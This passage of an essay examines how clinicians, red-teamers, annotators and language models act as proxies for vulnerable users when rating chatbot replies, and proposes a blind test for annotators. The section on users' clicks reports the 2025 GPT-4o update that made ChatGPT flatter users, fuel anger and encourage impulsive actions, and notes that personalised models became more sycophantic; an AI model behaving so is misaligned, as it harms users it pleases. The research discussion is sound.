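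A model's average rating can be close to disabled people's even when it misjudges particular comments. Disabled participants rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. They gave 1.33 for ableism to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still hurts them, while Claude gave it 6.6. A website that relied on such ratings could leave up the backhanded compliment and delete the complaint about the slur. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in four language models that judged remarks about autistic people. The models tended to react to keywords, while human annotators considered the context and who was speaking.

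Disabled people are a broad group. Of the 170 disabled participants in Phutane's research, 58% reported a psychological disorder, 32% were blind or had low vision, and 27% were autistic. A blind participant who rates a remark about autism is still partly a proxy, though probably a better one than someone who has never faced this kind of comment.

### Playing the vulnerable user

A red-teamer who plays a vulnerable user decides what the user asks, how they word it and how they react to the answer. A red-teamer playing a tenant three months behind on his rent might type, "I'm in serious debt and feeling desperate. Should I take out a payday loan?" A real tenant might ask only for the fastest way to get $400, which gives the chatbot far less warning. Handling the red-teamer's message well shows that the chatbot can respond to someone who announces that he is vulnerable.

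Sometimes the same person plays the user and rates the reply. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) told participants to "step into the shoes of fictional clients". The researchers supplied statements, each expressing a risk factor for suicide. Participants rewrote each statement as something the client might say, sent it to a chatbot and annotated the answer. Supplying the statements was sensible because it kept participants from covering only the risks that occurred to them. But a participant who writes a vague hint knows what it means, so they may judge the reply by an intention that no other reader could find in the message. They also can't report how the reply would feel to someone who is actually suicidal.

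Weidinger's team found evidence of what testers fail to imagine. They compared the topics of conversations from three red-teaming projects with those of real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations, but only about 1% of those in *STAR* and even less in the other two projects. The red-teamers had concentrated on subjects such as prejudice, crime and passwords. Some difference is expected, because testers were following instructions and users may flag an answer for being useless rather than harmful. Still, advice is where Kempermann's study found danger for vulnerable people, who can be harmed by a chatbot without attacking it. *Red teaming LLMs as socio-technical practice*, a study of red-teamers, reports that the way they think about risk leads them to overlook the context and the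 particular user.

Language models can also play the vulnerable user. In Bentley's study, clinicians wrote ten profiles and language models acted them out. Other clinicians then read the conversations and rated the user's suicide risk. Their ratings matched the intended level 72% of the time and were nearly always too low when they didn't match. The simulated users may have sounded calmer than the profiles required, in which case a chatbot could fail to respond to a supposedly high-risk user because the user didn't sound high-risk. Clinicians found the users' situations mostly realistic but their way of communicating only somewhat realistic.

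The 27 clinicians in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) rated its simulated users more highly, at 4.15 out of 5 for realism. When they rated how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was, their scores correlated only moderately with those of the study's automated judge (r = 0.49). In both studies, clinicians judged realism. They know how patients talk to them, but some people confide in a chatbot because they don't want to talk to a clinician, and those people may write quite differently.

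The simplest stand-in for a vulnerable user is a script. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) ran 150 scripted conversations with each chatbot it tested. The scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused every suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject. All the chatbots recommended help at first, but they varied widely in how long they kept recommending it, and newer versions stopped sooner. They continued for about one more refusal when the user expressed an intention to die than when the user expressed passive thoughts of death.

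Using a script is useful because every chatbot faces the same refusals, which could never happen in real crises. But a real person, unlike the script, might get annoyed and close the app, or change their mind and phone a friend. The results show which chatbots persist, but not whether a sixth recommendation would help a real person or drive them away. If the newer models had learned that people stop reading after the third, giving up sooner might even be an improvement. Only people who have been in that position could help settle this, but the test represents them with a script that always refuses.

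### When a proxy is the better choice

Some tests should use proxies even if vulnerable users would answer more accurately. Nobody should find out whether a reply encourages suicide by showing it to a suicidal person, or test a filter for sexual content on a child. The work can be hard on the proxies too. Bentley's clinicians had access to mental health support, and Weidinger's red-teamers could rest or opt out.

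Choosing raters from the group that hate speech targets means that they read most of it. Outsiders may miss some of the insults but can read them with less distress, so a developer has to weigh better labels against the harm of collecting them. Paying raters properly and letting them refuse makes the arrangement fairer, but the work is still painful.

The argument from harm also applies only in some cases. It is a good reason not to test dangerous replies on someone in crisis, but it doesn't rule out asking a person who recovered years ago which of two supportive replies would have helped. People in debt can safely read advice about budgeting, so if they are missing from a study like Kempermann's, the reason is more likely cost and convenience than protection. Children are a harder case because they can't consent for themselves and, as the research on children with cerebral palsy showed,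 their parents are imperfect judges of how they feel.

Experts may also see risks that users don't. One of Jafari's psychiatrists pointed out that telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive but delay treatment for years. Someone in a manic episode might love a reply encouraging their plan to spend all their savings. Training a chatbot only on what such users liked would make it more dangerous.

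This is a strong argument for asking experts about risk, although Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. Knowing about risk doesn't make experts good judges of what users want or can do. A clinician may prefer a reply that sends the user to a therapist, but a user who can't afford one may experience that reply as the end of the conversation. Jafari's team suggest that people with little access to care have the most to lose when a cautious chatbot cuts off a supportive exchange.

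A clinician who rates a reply as unsafe is giving a professional opinion, which can be right even if the user would have liked the reply. It becomes substitution if the developer records that opinion as the user's preference. Unlike a paternalistic carer, who at least knows what the person wanted, a developer who stores only one combined rating per reply can't tell whether a vulnerable user and a clinician would have disagreed, and so can't notice when it is overruling the user.

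Including vulnerable users doesn't by itself give them much influence. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) notes that public red-teaming events let people evaluate systems that companies have already built, but not shape those still in development. A disabled person at such an event could show that a chatbot's answer is insulting, but someone else would usually have already decided what the chatbot should say.

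## Blind tests and other safeguards for AI feedback

In a blind test of facilitated communication, the experimenter controls what each person sees. A developer could similarly control what annotators know about the user. Researchers have run such tests on language models, but nobody seems to have published one on human annotators who judge on behalf of an individual user.

### Giving a model the wrong user

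Some AI systems adapt their answers to a record of the user's past activity. To check whether a system uses the record, researchers swap in another user's and measure how much worse the system does. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) showed that this check can easily mislead. The language model in the study sorted news articles into 15 categories with the help of six earlier articles from the same user. It was right 79.4% of the time with the user's own articles and 69.2% with a random user's.

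Most of the ten-point drop occurred because the random user's articles were usually about other subjects and misled the model, rather than because the model had learned something personal. When the researchers substituted other people's articles from the same categories and with similar wording, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. A model trained without any history scored 77.1%, so the right history added about two points.

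He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tried a similar swap with models that imitate individual annotators. The models received a few past judgements, either from the annotator they were imitating or from other annotators, then predicted which of two replies that annotator would call more helpful, or whether they would be neutral. The predictions were right slightly more often with the annotator's own examples (51.5%) than with other annotators' (47.1%).

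The closest tests on people have them estimate the views of groups. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and language models estimate the share of women, men or non-binary people who would find a comment toxic. One check was whether a proxy's estimates for two groups differ on the comments where the groups' real ratings differ. Someone who gives the same answer for both groups would fail it. When the groups were men and non-binary people, human proxies did significantly better than most of the models.

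Developers often give annotators a description of a user without checking whether they use it. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a description of a person and judged which of two answers to a coding request would serve that person better. Their labels alone can't show whether they used the description or chose the answer they preferred themselves.

### A blind test for annotators

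The following design is a proposal, not a published method. It uses briefs, which are short descriptions of what a user wants.

1. Real users choose between two replies to a request of their own, and write a few sentences about what they usually like. A few days later, they make some of the choices again.
2. Annotators say which reply they would prefer for themselves. The researchers keep the pairs of replies on which annotators disagree with one another.
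3. At least a week later, the annotators see those pairs again and say which reply the user would prefer. The researchers randomly give one group the user's own brief, another group a different user's brief, and a third group no brief.
4. The researchers check whether the labels follow the brief or the annotator's own choice.

The different user should have made the same kind of request and chosen the opposite reply. This is easiest with common requests, such as a condolence note to a colleague, because both users can judge the same two drafts. The week's gap matters because people in the *Unpriming* experiments found it easier to set an answer aside just after expressing it. Until the test is over, annotators shouldn't know that some briefs belong to other users. No label based on a wrong brief should go into training data.

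Suppose the customer wants the short, formal note, and the other user wants the warm one.

| Annotator's own choice | Brief | Label if the annotator follows the brief | Label if the annotator follows their own taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | The customer's (short) | Short | Warm |
| Short | The customer's (short) | Short | Short |
| Warm | The other user's (warm) | Warm | Warm |
| Short | The other user's (warm) | Warm | Short |
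| Either | None | No brief to follow | The annotator's own choice |

A test of whether annotators follow a user's brief is informative when the brief conflicts with their own taste, as in tests of facilitated communication where the typist and the facilitator see different pictures. Giving annotators another user's brief is also useful, because the request itself may contain clues to what the customer wants. An annotator might pick a short note over a warm one because the customer's request sounded formal, without using the brief at all. If annotators pick the warm note more often after reading the other user's brief, the wording of the request can't be the reason, because the request hasn't changed.

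Suppose that 80% of annotators who like warm notes choose the warm note when the brief favours it, and 50% do when the brief favours the short one. For annotators who like short notes, the figures are 50% and 20%. Changing either the brief or the annotator's taste shifts the share who choose the warm note by 30 percentage points. If the annotator and the person they represent care equally strongly, the own-preference weight is about one half.

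The group without a brief shows what annotators do when they have little guidance. Relying on their own taste may then be reasonable, since it is some evidence of other people's. It would be more worrying if annotators with different tastes disagreed just as much when they had a clear brief.

### How many judgements it would take

Suppose the labels match the customer's choice 60% of the time with the right brief and 50% with the wrong one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about 385 independent judgements:

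(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

A 20-point difference would need only about 90 per group, but a five-point difference would need about 1,560.

Judgements from the same annotator aren't independent, because someone who misreads one brief will probably misread others. If each annotator gives *m* judgements, with correlation *r* between them, the researchers should multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, which is only a guess, they would need about 1,120 judgements from 56 annotators in each group. They would also need many different users, since they would mostly learn what three users are like from a thousand judgements about those three.

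Even a perfect proxy wouldn't match every choice, because users are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between the same AI replies twice, three days apart, and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. If people pick their real favourite 80% of the time, their two choices will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). On that rough assumption, a proxy who always knew the favourite would score 80%, so a score of 60% would be a third of the way from guessing (50%) to the best possible score (80%).

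The test would be fairly cheap. Annotators in He's study took just under a minute per judgement, so 3,360 judgements would take about 52 hours. At $12 an hour, the rate in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), they would cost roughly $630. Collecting the annotators' own choices would at least double the cost, and the users would need paying too.

Briefs should probably be short. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that human annotators judged about 20% of the facts in users' profiles relevant to a given prompt, while language models judged 40% to 60% relevant. A model that writes the briefs may therefore bury the useful facts among irrelevant ones.

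### What the test would miss

The test works only if the user can be asked, because the labels have to be compared with the user's own choice. It also measures only whether annotators use a brief, so it can't detect a false one. If a facilitator typed "I like long, cheerful answers" on behalf of a nonspeaking man, annotators could follow the brief perfectly and still pass on the facilitator's preference.

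A brief can also lead annotators to rely on stereotypes. This happened in a pilot for *EMPA* (2026) when annotators tried to react as people with unfamiliar lives, such as elite climbers or people with rare diseases. Their labels would still have changed with the brief, so the annotators might have seemed to be using it well. Comparing the labels with real climbers' choices would expose the problem, but researchers would first have to find climbers.

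### When to pay the people concerned

Couples who asked each other questions predicted far better than couples who only imagined the answers, and asking also seems to work better than imagining in annotation. In *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) had at least 50 women and 50 men rate the toxicity of each of 120 online comments. Other people estimated what percentage of women or men would find each comment toxic. When every annotator cost the same, asking members of the group for their own ratings was always more accurate for the same money. The proxies' estimates varied less, but they were typically too low for toxic comments and too high for harmless ones.

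Proxies did better when members of the group were hard to reach. If one member's rating cost as much as ten outsiders' estimates, and the budget covered only one member's rating, the outsiders' estimates were more accurate. With a small budget, it was best to collect many outsiders' estimates and correct them with one to three direct ratings per comment. With a large enough budget, asking the group directly was again best.

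Predicting isn't necessarily cheaper per answer either. Duan's team paid $1.20 to people who rated 24 comments for themselves and $1.60 to those who made estimates for 24. A developer saves money with proxies only if finding the right people is expensive.

Amin and colleagues found that one estimate from a language model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. But in a second dataset, the error of the model they tested grew as the groups became more specific, and was generally larger for less common groups, where developers most need a substitute. Developers also can't learn much about an individual from an accurate average. Knowing that 70% of customers like warm notes doesn't help them write for a customer who wants a short one.

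### Asking for both views

Developers who have to use proxies could ask each annotator two questions, "Which reply do you prefer?" and "Which would this user prefer?" This adds one judgement per item. If developers also have some users' real choices, they can use the answers to estimate the own-preference weight.

It might improve the predictions too. In Duan's study, people who estimated women's and men's reactions side by side were less biased about the other sex than people who estimated only one sex's reactions. This is only indirect evidence, because they were describing their own sex rather than themselves.

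Another option is to encourage empathy. *Labeling in Their Shoes* (2025) reports that annotators who first did an empathy exercise agreed with experts about 10% to 20% more than ordinary annotators did. But the standard was the experts' opinion, so the exercise may have taught annotators to think like experts rather than like the people concerned.

### Choosing whose labels count

A developer who already has labels from many kinds of people can decide how much each kind should count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for instance six women and six men, split evenly among four racial groups. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines those ratings into a verdict.

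Eighteen moderators of online communities used jury learning to design juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries that matched the original dataset would have had. This changed 14% of the verdicts. The system's average error in predicting individual jurors' ratings was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

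Jury learning requires developers to state whose opinion a label represents. But the jurors never see the new comments, so the system is itself a proxy for them. The method also needs annotators who gave their own opinions. If the women in the dataset had been guessing what other users would think, a jury of women would reproduce those guesses.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) avoids that problem because its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, rated AI replies to prompts they had written themselves. Each rating comes with an anonymous ID and a detailed profile, so researchers can tell which ratings came from the same person and what that person said they wanted. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of these participants to compare four models without knowing which was which.

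| Model | Chosen as favourite after the first reply |
|---|---|
| Trained on the participant's own ratings as well as everyone else's | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% |
| Model given a written description of the participant | 17.7% |

Training on real users' ratings helped, but tailoring the model to each person added little. Giving a model a participant's written description of their preferences made it less popular than the ordinary model, largely because its replies were shorter. The descriptions didn't seem out of date, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences.

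Kirk and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o, by then an old model, could stand in for the participants. They gave it each person's profile and the four conversations, and asked it to rank the conversations. It identified the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. Yet GPT-4o's average rankings across all participants matched the human averages almost perfectly, so a developer who checked only the averages would have seen no reason to keep asking people. The participants were paid about £5,500 in total, at £12 an hour for 52 minutes each.

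### Letting proxies say they don't know

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024), human judges read profiles of real survey respondents and predicted their answers to 300 questions. They were right 63% of the time overall and 71% on the 42 questions where they felt confident, but with so few confident answers, that difference could easily be luck. GPT-4 was right 62% of the time overall and 79% on the 48 questions where it reported high certainty, a more convincing improvement.

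Keeping only GPT-4's confident answers would have meant discarding 84% of the questions. Dropping them could bias the data, because proxies may be most confident about people who fit a stereotype. It would be better to send those questions to the people concerned, so that the developer spends money on asking where guessing is hardest.

Annotators also need a way to say that neither reply is better. The annotators in He's study chose "neutral" in 44% of comparisons about harmlessness and 31% of those about helpfulness. Language models judging the same replies without examples did so at most 4% of the time. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, annotators who judged which system a user would find more satisfying answered "about the same" in 22% of ratings and agreed with each other only 47% of the time. A form should offer separate answers for "the user wouldn't mind" and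 "I can't tell what the user would want."

### When users' own clicks mislead

Asking users directly keeps annotators' preferences out of the feedback, but users can like a reply that is bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

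OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In a trial before the release, the few users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and released it. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

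The testers were proxies, and they noticed something that the users' ratings didn't show. The ratings may still have recorded what users liked quite accurately, but a person who enjoys being told that quitting their job is brilliant may feel differently a month later.

Kirk's experiment found the same problem on a smaller scale. The models trained on participants' ratings were more sycophantic than the others and more likely to act like a friend, and participants rated replies with these traits higher, even after the researchers controlled for the replies' length. It would help to ask users again after a few weeks and to keep experts' warnings separate from users' preferences.

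### Matching the safeguard to the user

Developers should ask users directly when they can. For the condolence note, the chatbot could offer both drafts. For training, the developer could pay a varied sample of users to judge replies to their own requests, and follow up later on advice that might turn out badly. Where annotators still judge most of the replies, a blind test on a sample of these users would show how far to trust the labels.

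Some people can choose only with support, such as a woman with an intellectual disability who can pick one of two cards but needs a helper to keep her attention on the task. A device could read two short replies to her through headphones, one for each card. The helper wouldn't hear the replies or know which card stood for which, and the device would sometimes switch which side each reply was on. If the woman keeps choosing the same reply wherever it appears, the choice is almost certainly hers. If she keeps choosing the same side, the cause may be habit or the helper's influence. This takes longer than asking the helper what the woman likes, but it makes every choice a blind test.

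Developers can't check a proxy's answers directly when the user can't be asked, for instance during a suicidal crisis. The user's earlier statements are the best starting point, if there are any. Otherwise, developers can ask people who have recovered from a similar crisis which replies would have helped, and ask clinicians which replies are dangerous. They could also run the blind test with the recovered people standing in for users, though annotators who predict their answers well might still misjudge someone in crisis. Developers should record who gave each label and on what basis, and let annotators leave a label blank.
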